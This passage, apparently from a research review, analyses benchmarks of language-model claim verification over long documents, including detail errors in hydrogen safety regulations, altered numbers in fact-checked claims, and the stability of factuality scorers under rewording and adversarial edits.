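Liu and colleagues, who sorted errors in safety rules into five kinds, also built a benchmark from such rules, DetailBench (April 2026). It draws on 172 real documents, including Chinese hydrogen standards and American and European regulations, and 150 synthetic ones. A model gets up to 15 documents and a question, such as whether a hydrogen storage system that operates at 75 megapascals complies with the rules. It must answer the question and list the relevant requirements, each with its threshold, unit, scope, obligation and conditions.

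The detail error rate is the share of these details that the model gets wrong. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B did without extra training.

| Input | Documents | Details wrong | Compliance verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000–16,000 tokens | 1–3 | 22% | 71% |
| 16,000–32,000 tokens | 3–8 | 29% | 64% |
| 32,000–64,000 tokens | 8–15 | 36% | 58% |

Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell by nearly the same amount on details (from 78% to 64%) and verdicts (from 71% to 58%). They conclude that accuracy on details falls faster than overall accuracy. This is true when measured by the number of errors, which rose by 64% for details and 45% for verdicts.

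The figures also overstate the effect of length. Longer inputs contained more documents, so the model had more similar rules to confuse. Liu and colleagues give the model's context window as 32,000 tokens, so the longest inputs didn't fit. The rise from 22% to 29% is more reliable evidence of that effect. Larger models made fewer mistakes, averaging error rates of 16% for GPT-4o and 14% for Qwen2.5-72B, but the breakdown by length covers only the 7-billion-parameter model.

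Fine-tuning on answers that differ in a single detail cut the small model's average error rate from 28% to 11%. The rate still rose with length, from 8% to 15%.

One of the model's mistakes before this training is especially relevant to fact-checking. The standard sets the limit at 70 megapascals, but when asked about the store operating at 75, the model answered that the limit was 75, copying the figure from the question. Claims can also contain figures, and a checker that copied them in this way would find support for almost any number.

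### Scientific papers and other sources

*SciClaimEval* (2026) pairs claims from scientific papers with evidence such as tables and figures. The researchers slightly changed the evidence so that one version supports the claim and the other refutes it. Pair accuracy was lower than F1 for every model. Most models did better with the evidence alone than with additional text from the paper.

Newer models show the same gap between the two scores. *SciTrue* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 reached an F1 of 84.5 out of 100 on this benchmark but a pair accuracy of only 69.9%. If it judged about 84.5% of single items correctly, the lowest possible pair accuracy would be 69%. Its actual score is close to that minimum, so when it failed a pair, it must usually have given both versions the same verdict, as GPT-4o did with the novels.

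*SciTrue* also shows how easily a test can give away the answers. A group of models reached a pair accuracy of 73.0%. A similar group reached 93.5% when the researchers used the fact that each pair has one supported and one refuted item. The competition's rules allowed this, but someone checking a real claim doesn't have a second version known to have the opposite verdict. Pair accuracy is a good measure of a checker only if the checker judges each item separately.

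When the evidence is too large to read in full, models have to search or calculate. *ClaimDB* (2026) tests this by having models judge claims about large databases, with three possible verdicts, including "not enough information". GPT-5-mini did best of the 30 models, and 17 got less than 55% right.

Longer documents don't always lead to lower scores. In the Arabic part of *LC-Eval* (2025), GPT-4o was slightly more accurate on texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens than on texts of 4,000 to 8,000, on both of the benchmark's measures. Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate on the longer texts. The benchmark doesn't test the same claim in documents of different lengths, so GPT-4o may have scored higher on the longer texts because their claims were easier.

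### Do results from fiction carry over?

The overall gap between people and models looked similar for fiction and finance in 2024. GPT-4o scored about 21 points below readers on single claims about novels. With retrieval, it scored about 17 points below experts on Zhao and colleagues' claims about company filings. But the filings were on average a third as long as the novels, and models can make different kinds of mistakes on the two even when the overall gaps are similar.

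Numbers are the clearest reason for caution in applying results from novels to other long texts. In novels, wrong numbers were among the easiest errors to catch. In regulations, the small Qwen model was wrong most often on units (34%) and thresholds (30%). These results come from different models and different tasks, one to find errors in a summary and the other to give the details themselves. But a plausible explanation is that most novels have few numbers that could be confused, while a regulation or an annual report may have hundreds. When a novel did have two similar numbers, one for each of two armies, DeepSeek-v4-flash mixed them up.

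Novels are also harder because they leave much unsaid. A reader may have to infer from several scenes who wrote a letter or why a friendship ended. Annual reports usually state their facts outright, so many claims about them resemble the NoCha pairs that a sentence or two could settle. Both models and search did better on those pairs, so models would probably judge such claims more accurately than their overall scores on novels suggest.

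Results on novels may be a better guide for claims that depend on the order of events, such as whether a company disclosed a loss before or after its directors sold their shares. The dates may be on different pages, and the people and events in a false claim can all be correct. GPT-5.2-chat missed almost two thirds of the errors in the order of events in novels. Explicit dates should make such errors easier to catch in a filing, but neither DetailBench nor the tests on scientific papers measures this.

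## What happens when the numbers in a claim are changed?

When someone puts a wrong number into a true claim, leading models reject the claim about nine times in ten, at least when the evidence is only a page or two long. They do far worse when the edit replaces the number with # signs or puts a minus sign in front of it. These two edits account for most of the worst results in Aarnes and Setty's test of altered numbers, and one of them may not test how well models read numbers.

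### Claims that fact-checkers had already judged

The test's claims come from *QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 15,514 real claims containing quantities or dates. Professional fact-checkers at 45 organisations had already judged all of them. About 58% are false, 19% true and 23% "conflicting", meaning partly right. Almost half are statistics, such as an unemployment rate, and about a quarter concern dates. V and colleagues also found that 36% of the claims worth checking in American presidential debates involve numbers.

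Some of the claims are false even though their numbers match the evidence. One such claim is that American families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794 under a Republican plan. The evidence contains both figures, but the increase would affect only 8 million households, and most families at that income or below would pay nothing extra.

In 2024, the best system, using evidence from a web search, scored 58.3 out of 100 on these claims in macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three verdicts so that rare verdicts count as much as common ones. Always answering "false" would score 24.2, and GPT-4, given a few worked examples, scored 36.5. Partly right claims were the hardest. Those models are old, but *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which describes a fact-checking competition, cites earlier studies and still calls numerical claims harder for language models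 than other claims.

V and colleagues use "gold evidence" more loosely than usual to mean the paragraphs in which fact-checkers justified their verdicts, so the person who wrote the evidence already knew the answer. A sample record on the *QuanTemp* project page pairs a claim about jobs from a Rhode Island tax repeal with the opening of PolitiFact's article about that claim, which begins by discussing a senator's yacht. Such an article may digress, but unlike an annual report, it discusses the claim that the model has to judge.

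### Six ways to edit a number

Aarnes and Setty removed the fact-checkers' summaries, which could have given away the verdict, and edited the numbers in the remaining true and false claims. They checked the edited claims by hand and discarded invalid ones. The models had to answer "true" (supported) or "false" (refuted) based on the evidence.

| Edit | Original | Label-preserving version | Label-flipping version | True claims edited |
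|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in words | 12 | twelve | fifteen | 213 |
| Approximation | 1,025 dollars | about 1000 dollars | about 1200 dollars | 170 |
| Range | 25 percent | between 20 and 30 percent | between 30 and 40 percent | 188 |
| Random replacement | 100,000 | none | 423,823 | 213 |
| Minus sign (percentages only) | 4% | none | -4% | 51 |
| Masking | 100,000 | none | ####### | 213 |

Aarnes and Setty made the same edits to false claims but never turned a false claim into a true one, because a claim can be false for reasons other than its number, as with the tax increase. A model could therefore score 100% on every label-flipping edit by always answering "false". Each commercial model judged 5,298 edited claims, including those made from false claims.

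The edits also change the numbers by different amounts. To make a false claim with the number written in words, the program raises the number by 10%, although the published examples show larger changes. To make a false approximation, it multiplies the number by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5 and rounds it. A wrong number written in words is harder to catch partly because it's closer to the right one.

Aarnes and Setty used three kinds of prompt. The zero-shot prompt contained only instructions. The two-shot prompt added one true and one false claim with their evidence. The third, which they call perturbation-aware, included a warning that numbers in the evidence might not match the claim, along with six short examples, one for each edit. In one example, the claim is that Saturn has 789 moons and the evidence gives 274. In another, the claim is that Wembley Stadium seats "######" and the evidence gives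 90,000. The correct answer in all six examples is "false".

The commercial models were GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The open ones were Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-R1-32B and two small models that Aarnes and Setty left out of the main results. They ran several models with and without step-by-step reasoning.

### Ordinary wrong numbers and strange ones

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts with the zero-shot prompt and reasoning switched on.

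| Claim | Correct answer | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited true claim | True | 76 | 72 | 86 |
| Same number in words | True | 77 | 72 | 85 |
| Correct approximation | True | 75 | 68 | 79 |
| Range containing the number | True | 73 | 62 | 78 |
| Unedited false claim | False | 95 | 92 | 96 |
| Wrong number in words | False | 86 | 83 | 78 |
| Wrong approximation | False | 94 | 89 | 89 |
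| Range missing the number | False | 92 | 90 | 88 |
| Random number | False | 89 | 90 | 88 |
| Minus sign added | False | 33 | 59 | 34 |
| Number masked | False | 20 | 17 | 12 |

All three models caught most of the ordinary wrong numbers. Writing a number in words without changing its value made almost no difference, so the models can match "twelve" with 12. They had some trouble with correct approximations and ranges, especially Gemini without reasoning, which accepted 83% of the unedited true claims but only 44% of those in which a correct range replaced the exact figure.

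Weaker models missed many more ordinary errors. GPT-4o mini caught only 57% of the wrong numbers written as words. Qwen3-32B caught 59% without reasoning and 78% with it, and DeepSeek-R1-32B improved from 56% to 69% with reasoning. Gemini did about equally well with or without it.

The two worked examples often made models worse at catching wrong numbers. Llama 3.3 70B caught 82% of the wrong ranges without the examples and 58% with them, while its accuracy on unedited true claims rose from 87% to 92%. The examples seem to have made it more likely to answer "true". Results for GPT-5 and o3 hardly changed.

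No model rejected more than 26% of the masked claims with the zero-shot prompt. With the same prompt, scores on the minus-sign claims ranged from 25% for GPT-4o mini and o3 to 63% for Llama 3.3 70B.

### What the models wrote when they were wrong

Aarnes and Setty read the reasoning of Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash to see why models failed. They focused on errors that disappeared when the prompt included edited examples, so the cases show what can go wrong but not how often each error occurs.

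Models often dismissed the minus sign as a typo or a misplaced hyphen. This is a mistake if the claim is about inflation or growth, which can be negative. It's more forgivable for an unemployment rate, because "-4%" is impossible and a human reader might also assume a typo.

When the numbers in a claim were masked, models tended to fill them in. One claim was that state offices had bought more than "$##########" in vehicles. Gemini found "more than $11 million" in the evidence, treated the # signs as a placeholder for that figure and answered "true".

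Models also accept claims with small numerical discrepancies. One claim put federal money per COVID-19 case at $330,000 for some states and $13,200 for New York, where the evidence had $300,000 and $12,000. Gemini's response mentioned the difference but called the claim "essentially true". It rejected the claim when its prompt included the edited examples. Whether a 10% error makes a claim false depends on what the claim is for, and a newspaper might accept an error that an auditor would not.

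Other errors came with very long reasoning, which Aarnes and Setty call overthinking. One claim said that 34,000 veterans had lost their health insurance because of a politician's vote, while the evidence put the number at 23,000 at most. Qwen's reasoning identified this discrepancy, then repeated itself for nearly 7,000 tokens, including "23,000" 198 times and "34,000" 135 times. With the edited examples, Qwen rejected the claim in about 200 tokens.

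Aarnes and Setty's other example of overthinking is less convincing. The claim was that young people had taken more than 1 million of more than 2 million work opportunities, and the evidence gave 1.1 million of 2.5 million. They write that the model should have rejected the claim, but the evidence supports it as printed. They may have quoted the unedited version of the claim by mistake.

### Edited examples make models stricter

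Aarnes and Setty published results with edited examples for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B. Both improved greatly on minus signs. With reasoning, Gemini's score rose from 59% to 88% and Qwen's from 34% to 74%. The gains on masked numbers were less even. Without reasoning, Qwen's score rose from 16% to 68%, but Gemini's rose only from 26% to 29%, even though the Wembley example showed how to treat a masked number.

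Along with these gains, reasoning made Gemini and Qwen less accurate on unedited true claims. Gemini's accuracy fell from 72% to 63%. Qwen's fell from 86% to either 71% or 78%, because two of the published tables imply different figures.

The examples may have made models better at comparing numbers, or only more likely to answer "false". We can check this with numbers in words, approximations and ranges, the three edits that have both versions. The next table combines their results, weighted by the number of claims, and gives the balanced accuracy in the last column.

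| Model | Right numbers accepted | Wrong numbers rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 62% → 66% | 90% → 92% | 76% → 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 67% → 59% | 87% → 90% | 77% → 74% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 74% → 59% | 72% → 84% | 73% → 71% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 81% → 69% | 85% → 93% | 83% → 81% |

The examples lowered the average in three of the four cases. The models rejected more wrong numbers, but they also rejected more right ones. This isn't surprising, since every example in the prompt had the answer "false". With an equal number of true examples, such as a correct range, the models might still reject more wrong numbers while rejecting fewer right ones, but Aarnes and Setty didn't test this. Fine-tuning on edited claims is a more thorough remedy than adding examples to a prompt.

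### A newer model gets almost the same scores

In October 2026, Aarnes and Setty tested GPT-5.4 Pro, and again Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the six edits in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*. They used a zero-shot prompt and a slightly different set of claims, with 264 true and 615 false before editing. The table compares these results with GPT-5's from the year before.

| Claim | GPT-5 (2025) | GPT-5.4 Pro (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2026) |
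|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited true claim | 76% | 78% | 75% |
| Unedited false claim | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| Wrong number in words | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Wrong approximation | 94% | 93% | 92% |
| Range missing the number | 92% | 93% | 92% |
| Random number | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Minus sign added | 33% | 39% | 54% |
| Number masked | 20% | 17% | 20% |

These scores exclude replies without a usable verdict. This hardly affects GPT-5.4 Pro, which gave no usable verdict for about 3% of the label-flipping edits. Gemini gave none for about 14%, so its scores would be noticeably lower if such replies counted as wrong.

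GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro had similar results, but the newer and stronger model should have done better if the failures came from misreading numbers. The failures may instead come from how the test defines a correct answer, or from a convention for handling typos and blanks that newer models share with older ones. GPT-5.4 Pro is no longer among the strongest models, and neither study includes its successors.

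Models may also remember some of these claims, which V and colleagues gathered from fact-checks available in November 2023. Aarnes and Setty acknowledge this risk, but neither of their studies tests models without evidence, which would show whether they remember the claims.

Smaller models are more accurate when the number changes by a larger amount. Qwen3-8B was correct about 88% of the time when the new number was within 10% of the old one, and about 97% of the time when it differed by more than 100%. These figures include claims that were already false before the edit, which are easier to judge, so they probably understate how often the model misses a small change to a true claim.

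### Is a claim with a missing number false?

Masking has a large effect on the published averages. In the abstract of the 2026 study, GPT-5.4 Pro has an accuracy of 74.0% on label-flipping edits. The number of correct answers can be calculated from the percentages for each edit, and the published average matches only if it includes the unedited true claims.

| What the average covers | Correct | Total | Accuracy |
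|---|---|---|---|
| Six edits and unedited true claims (as published) | 923 | 1,248 | 74.0% |
| Six edits | 723 | 992 | 72.9% |
| Without masking | 689 | 792 | 87.0% |
| Without masking or minus signs | 669 | 741 | 90.3% |

Leaving out masking raises Gemini's average to about 88%.

Aarnes and Setty count a masked claim as false because it omits its number, but no evidence can contradict "Wembley Stadium has a seating capacity of ######". If the models could choose among three verdicts, the natural answer would be "not enough evidence", since the claim gives no figure to check. One could even call the claim trivially true, because the stadium has some seating capacity. The mask also has one # for each character in the original number, so the figure in the evidence fits the gap exactly.

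"True" is a poor answer to a claim whose number has been masked, but GPT-5.4 Pro gave it for 83% of such claims. It gave that answer slightly less often (78%) when the same kind of claims kept their numbers, perhaps because a number is one more detail that could be wrong. A checker that fills in blanks could be dangerous with scanned documents, where a smudge may hide a digit. Masking is therefore worth testing, but it measures how models treat incomplete claims and is weak evidence of whether they can tell 12 from 21.

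Language models that review research papers also lower their scores only slightly when numbers are missing. *PaperAnchor* (2026) describes an experiment in which putting five wrong numbers in a paper's text, contradicting the rest of the paper, lowered review scores by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Deleting the five numbers lowered the scores by slightly less. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values. The researchers conclude that the models detected the errors but barely lowered the scores for them. However, a model that repeats a wrong number in its summary of the paper may not have detected the error.

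### Minus signs rest on about fifty claims

The results for minus signs are much less precise than the others because only percentages received this edit, which left 51 claims. GPT-5.4 Pro got 20 right (39%), with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. GPT-5 got 17 right (33%), so the apparent improvement is a difference of three claims. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 Pro could also be due to chance.

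Even the top of GPT-5.4 Pro's range, about 53%, is far below its scores on ordinary wrong numbers, so the weakness is real. But its importance depends on how often such claims occur. People usually write that profits "fell by 4%", and a model that misses a stray minus sign might still detect a change from "fell" to "rose", which the test doesn't include.

### A lean towards "false" looks like robustness

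Both studies measure robustness as the difference between a model's accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on the same claims after an edit makes them false. The difference therefore also depends on whether the model tends to answer "true" or "false" regardless of the claim.

Suppose a model ignores the evidence and randomly answers "true" to 70% of claims. It gets 70% of the true claims right but only 30% of those made false by changing a number, a drop of 40 points. A model that randomly answers "true" to 30% of claims goes from 30% to 70% accuracy, a gain of 40 points. The second model looks much more robust, even though neither compares the numbers in the claim with those in the document.

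This helps explain why several models appear to improve when the numbers are wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning gained 17 points on wrong approximations in the 2025 test, mainly because it had rejected 28% of true claims and so started from a low score. In 2026, Aarnes and Setty acknowledged that a tendency to answer "false" inflates scores on edits that flip a claim's label.

A fairer approach is to compare how often a model accepts the right and wrong versions of the same claims:

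| Edit | GPT-5.4 Pro accepts right version | GPT-5.4 Pro accepts wrong version |
|---|---|---|
| Number in words | 81% | 14% |
| Approximation | 77% | 7% |
| Range | 82% | 7% |

These gaps are large, so GPT-5.4 Pro clearly responds to the numbers. Its pair accuracy would be lower than its scores on wrong numbers suggest. The published figures imply a pair accuracy between 76% and 82% for ranges and between 70% and 77% for approximations, but Aarnes and Setty don't report which pairs the model got right, so the exact values are unknown.

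GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 22% of the unedited true claims but accepted only about 10% of the claims with ordinary wrong numbers. Some of those rejections may be reasonable, because removing the fact-checkers' summaries may have removed evidence the model needed.

### Where the "up to 62%" comes from

According to the abstract of Aarnes and Setty's 2025 study, even leading commercial models lose up to 62% of their accuracy. The official record of the version published in conference proceedings that December has the same figure. But the study's results include larger falls. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell 74.1 percentage points, from 85.4% on unedited true claims to 11.3% on masked ones. With two worked examples, GPT-4o fell 72.9 points. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, had the largest fall in the main results, at 82.6 points.

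All of these falls come from masking. Excluding masking, the largest fall for any commercial model is 62.2 points, for GPT-4o mini on minus signs with two worked examples in the prompt. The 62% figure may come from this result or from Gemini 2.5 Flash's 62.1-point fall on masking with the same kind of prompt.

If we also leave out minus signs, the largest fall for a commercial model is 38.9 points, again for GPT-4o mini with two worked examples, on wrong numbers written as words. This is a serious failure on a simple task. But GPT-5 and o3 had no fall on the four ordinary edits, with or without worked examples. The headline figure describes how older or smaller models handle unusual edits, and is a poor summary of how leading models handle wrong numbers.

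### The prompts were short

Aarnes and Setty also conclude that longer context generally reduces accuracy. Their evidence is that wrong answers tended to come with longer prompts and longer reasoning than right ones. The table gives average token counts for Qwen3-32B with reasoning.

| Edit | Prompt, right answers | Prompt, wrong answers | Reasoning, right answers | Reasoning, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
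| Number in words | 1,240 | 1,648 | 378 | 796 |
| Approximation | 1,304 | 2,159 | 371 | 1,265 |
| Range | 1,315 | 1,963 | 401 | 698 |
| Random replacement | 1,324 | 1,576 | 364 | 713 |
| Minus sign | 1,073 | 1,215 | 339 | 847 |
| Masking | 1,018 | 1,235 | 428 | 717 |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the prompts were only about 3% longer when it was wrong, but its reasoning was 38% longer.

These correlations have other plausible explanations. Fact-checkers probably write longer articles about complicated claims, which would be harder to judge at any length. Long reasoning may result from difficulty rather than cause it, since a model will write more before it answers when a claim is hard. Length also doesn't explain the differences between edits. Qwen's prompts were shorter, on average, when it was wrong on masked numbers than when it was right on approximations.

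Comparing the three kinds of prompt doesn't isolate the effect of length either. Adding two worked examples often lowered accuracy on edited claims, while adding six edited examples usually raised it, though both additions made the prompt longer. The content of the extra text evidently mattered more than its length. Aarnes and Setty did not test the same edited claims with different amounts of filler text.

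The evidence texts were short. In the 2026 version, the median was 535 words, a little over a page, and the longest in any part of the collection was 6,943 words, or about 17 pages, which is still only a fraction of a typical company filing. The results therefore apply to a checker that already has the right page of the port authority's report and must decide whether that page supports a 12 or a 21 percent cut in diesel use. They don't show how many more wrong numbers the checker would accept if it had to read all 200 pages.

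## Do verdicts hold when the wording changes but the meaning does not?

Ordinary rewording usually has little effect on how often language models judge claims correctly. It affects the small scoring models that researchers use to check summaries more. The published failure rates are probably too high, though, because many edits that were supposed to preserve the meaning changed it. Deliberate attacks cause more errors than ordinary rewording, especially when the attacker can add text to the evidence.

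A checker is invariant if it gives the same verdict after a label-preserving edit, such as changing "diesel use fell by 12 percent" to "the authority burned 12 percent less diesel". Checkers should be invariant, but invariance alone doesn't show that a checker works, because one that answers "supported" to everything is perfectly invariant. A checker that accepts only sentences copied from the report would catch every wrong number, but it would also reject every paraphrase. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for language models that grade text, therefore includes both edits that should reverse a grade and edits to wording, layout and length that should not affect it.

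### Seven edits to summaries of long documents

Mujahid and colleagues tested only whether verdicts stay the same under edits that should not change them. They used summaries of 260 science fiction stories (averaging about 6,000 tokens), 351 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights (about 11,000) and 100 sets of computer science papers (about 15,000). GPT-4o edited each summary in seven ways: paraphrasing it, simplifying its sentences, swapping in synonyms, reducing its vocabulary, shortening it, restating it with logically equivalent negations, and adding an unrelated sentence from the source.

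Six automatic scorers then rated the summaries. BARTScore measures how likely a summarising model is to write each sentence given the source text. The two versions of SummaC test whether one sentence implies another. AlignScore, UniEval and MiniCheck are models trained to judge how well a text supports a statement, though AlignScore and UniEval were also trained on other tasks. MiniCheck received whole documents, while the others rated each sentence against retrieved snippets and kept the highest rating. The table gives average scores, where 1 means full support.

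| Scorer | Judgments: original | Judgments: paraphrased | Judgments: shortened | Judgments: negated | Stories: original → negated | Papers: original → negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.56 → 0.30 | 0.32 → 0.19 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.68 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.32 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.21 → 0.20 |
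| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.18 → 0.13 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.23 → 0.22 | 0.23 → 0.22 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 → 0.02 | 0.03 → 0.02 |

On average, paraphrasing or shortening hardly changed the MiniCheck and UniEval scores, but negation cut them roughly in half. The other four scorers were less stable on court judgments. AlignScore dropped by 0.14 when GPT-4o paraphrased the summaries, and BARTScore's already low score fell by almost half.

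Mujahid and colleagues attribute the trouble with legal text to its long sentences and specialised terms. That may be right, but the scores for stories and papers had less room to fall. BARTScore, for example, looks steady on stories only because it scores almost every summary near zero.

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, so Mujahid and colleagues measured how far each summary's score moved in either direction. The scores moved most for judgments and least for papers. Mujahid and colleagues suggest that the wording of a claim matters less for papers because papers repeat the same evidence. A simpler explanation is that the summaries of judgments have about 4 sentences and those of papers about 43, and averaging over more sentences evens out random changes. If each sentence's score were equally unstable and the changes were independent, the scores for papers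 would move about a third as much as those for judgments (√(4.2/43.2) ≈ 0.31).

Some of the changes aren't errors at all. An added sentence from the source is true, so it should raise the average. SummaC-ZS gave the summaries of judgments 0.38 on average. Adding one sentence with a perfect score to 4.2 sentences gives

(4.2 × 0.38 + 1) / 5.2 ≈ 0.50,

which is close to the 0.48 that SummaC-ZS gave. The scorer was doing what its formula requires.

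### Did the negations keep the meaning?

A sound negation of "diesel use fell" is "diesel use did not rise or stay the same", but GPT-4o often seems to have changed the meaning when it negated sentences. Mujahid and colleagues used another model to look for contradictions between the edited sentences and the original summaries. It flagged 54% of negated sentences in papers, 56% in judgments and 68% in stories, compared with at most about 5% of sentences for the other six edits.

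They argue that this is expected, because a negated sentence can look contradictory on its own even if the whole summary still means the same thing. The model that looked for contradictions may also have misread negations. But their published example clearly changes the meaning. The original summary says that certain programs learn from observations of fluids, usually in large datasets, while the edited one says that they do not learn from observations, usually in small datasets. The original also describes reliable performance as an unsolved problem, and the edited one describes unreliable performance as a solved problem.

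A scorer should give this edited summary a lower rating. If many of the negated summaries are like it, UniEval's drop from 0.73 to 0.32 on papers is largely correct, and AlignScore's nearly constant score is an error. No one checked the edits by hand, so we don't know how many changed the meaning.

Separate evidence indicates that some scorers do have trouble with negation. It comes from *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024), the earlier study on which this one is modelled, which used mostly short texts such as news stories and dialogues. In one example, a summary says that someone was mistaken about the date of an exam, and the edited version says that the person did not realise the exam was not on the day they thought. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores after edits of this kind, even though the meaning was the same.

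### Wider snippets and whole documents

The snippets in the main test contained the best-matching sentence and one sentence on either side. Wider snippets helped AlignScore on stories and papers, as they did on judgments. Adding two sentences on either side of the matching sentence, rather than using it alone, raised AlignScore's average from 0.10 to 0.24 on stories and from 0.15 to 0.27 on papers. UniEval gained only 0.02 or 0.03 on each of the three collections.

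Using whole documents made a bigger difference. MiniCheck's average score for the unedited summaries of stories was 0.19 with the widest snippets and 0.56 with the full text. For judgments, the average rose from 0.60 to 0.84. People wrote these summaries, so most of the sentences are presumably true, and the low scores probably reflect missing evidence.

Mujahid and colleagues write that wider snippets make scores more stable in some domains. But their published results by snippet width cover only the unedited summaries. These results show that scores rise with more context, but they don't show that rewording affects scores less.

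### Claims that resemble much of the document

Mujahid and colleagues also examined whether general claims are harder to check than specific ones. They measured how closely each summary sentence *s* resembles the whole document *D*, which has *n* sentences *d*₁ to *d*ₙ:

Sim(*s*, *D*) = [cos(*s*, *d*₁) + … + cos(*s*, *d*ₙ)] / *n*.

Here cos is the cosine similarity between the lists of numbers that an embedding model assigns to two sentences. A value close to 1 means the model represents the sentences as nearly identical in meaning.

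Suppose the port's report has 1,000 sentences. The claim that the authority reduced its environmental impact might have a similarity of 0.5 with 600 of them and 0.1 with the rest, for an average of 0.34. The claim that vehicles burned 4.4 million litres of diesel in 2023 might have a similarity of 0.9 with five sentences and 0.1 with the others, for an average of about 0.10.

Scores fell as similarity rose, more sharply on judgments than on stories. AlignScore and BARTScore showed the largest drops. On papers, scores often rose instead, especially those from UniEval and MiniCheck. Mujahid and colleagues attribute the drop to dispersed evidence. They think scores rose on papers because several papers state the same thing, so a single snippet is enough.

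Both explanations are plausible, but together they show that the formula measures dispersed evidence poorly. It gives a high value to a claim whose evidence is spread over 50 pages, but also to a claim that is repeated in full on each of 50 pages. It would give a low value to the claim that diesel use fell by 12 percent, even though checking that claim requires figures from two distant pages.

The lower scores don't establish that the scorers are less reliable on general claims either. People may make more mistakes when they compress a long judgment into one sentence than when they report a date, in which case the lower scores would be correct. The comparison uses different sentences rather than two versions of the same one, so without human verdicts on those sentences, it can't distinguish a scorer that correctly detects errors from one that wrongly rejects broad claims.

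### Does length make the problem worse?

Mujahid and colleagues say that the brittleness found on short texts persists on long ones and often gets worse. The claim that it persists is well supported. Four of their scorers also appear in the earlier study, where UniEval, AlignScore and SummaC-Conv were already overly sensitive to harmless edits.

Ramprasad and Wallace also tested whether scores rose when people corrected a faulty summary. Scores from QuestEval, which generates questions and compares the answers, barely changed. Adding a phrase about the document that contained no facts raised scores from several other scorers by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction did. In an extreme case, MiniCheck's score for a claim about water rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

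GPT-4o-mini, a general language model prompted to rate the summary, gave the steadiest scores. But when the source text contradicted common knowledge, it scored, in only about 3% of cases, a summary that was true in the real world above one that the text supported. Mujahid and colleagues did not include a prompted model like this, so their results may make current checkers look less robust than they are.

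The evidence that verdicts are less stable for longer documents is weak. The two studies used different summaries, edits and versions of MiniCheck, and neither tested the same edited summary against both a short and a long version of its source. Within the long-document study, scores were steadiest for the papers, which were the longest texts.

### When someone chooses the wording to mislead

An attacker may be able to write the claim but not change the evidence, like a press officer who chooses how to describe the port's diesel use but can't alter the published report. In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) tested simple changes that either might make, deliberately or by accident. They applied 16 kinds of edit to about 10,000 FEVER claims and left the short evidence unchanged. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts when models chose among three options. They fine-tuned BERT,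 an older encoder, on FEVER and gave the other models only instructions.

| Claim | BERT | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 94 | 77 | 73 | 57 |
| Contractions ("didn't") | 81 | 76 | 70 | 48 |
| Numbers in words | 82 | 75 | 70 | 47 |
| Synonyms | 81 | 74 | 70 | 47 |
| Swapped letters | 72 | 70 | 66 | 39 |
| Many letters replaced by lookalike digits and symbols | 49 | 51 | 47 | 37 |

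The losses from the mildest edits are suspiciously similar. Most short claims presumably contain neither a number nor a phrase that can be contracted, yet both edits lower BERT's score by at least 12 points. Mamta and Cocarascu may have prepared or selected the edited claims differently from the unedited ones. If we compare synonyms with contractions instead of with the unedited claims, no model's score drops by more than 1.5 points.

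Heavy spelling changes substantially reduce accuracy, but some of these edits also change the facts. One swap turned 1997 into 1979 in a claim about when *No Way Out* was released. Gemma and Llama then answered "refuted", which the test counts as wrong. Replacing "good" with "nice" in the film title *A Good Day to Die Hard* is a similar mistake.

Invalid edits are also common when language models write the attacks. In *AtomEval* (Cen, 2026), annotators judged 217 of 420 rewrites of false FEVER claims invalid. In one published example, the original claim wrongly dates a film to 2010 and the rewrite gives the correct year, 2007, so a checker that accepts this part of the claim hasn't been fooled. In a larger test against a small fine-tuned checker, the most successful combination of attack and model had a raw success rate of 56%, which fell to 34% after an automatic filter removed invalid rewrites.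 The filter makes mistakes, so the 34% is approximate.

More realistic rewording has smaller effects. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, tested 11 open models on scientific claims, each paired with an image of a table or figure. A language model had edited the claims, either by polishing them in one of five ways, such as correcting the grammar or making the tone more cautious, or by adding a single word. Pair accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount in only four of the 77 combinations of model and edit, and rose significantly in one.

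Cautious wording made all 11 models more likely to answer "supported". Even when the evidence refuted the claim, the probability rose by 2 to 9 percentage points. Part of this increase may be justified, because "roughly 13 percent" is compatible with more figures than "13 percent". In a sample of the rewrites, human judges thought 82% kept the original meaning, but they often disagreed about which ones did.

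Stable accuracy doesn't mean that every verdict is stable, and an attacker can try several wordings and use the one that works. If each rewording has an independent 5% chance of changing a correct verdict, at least one of five will do so with probability

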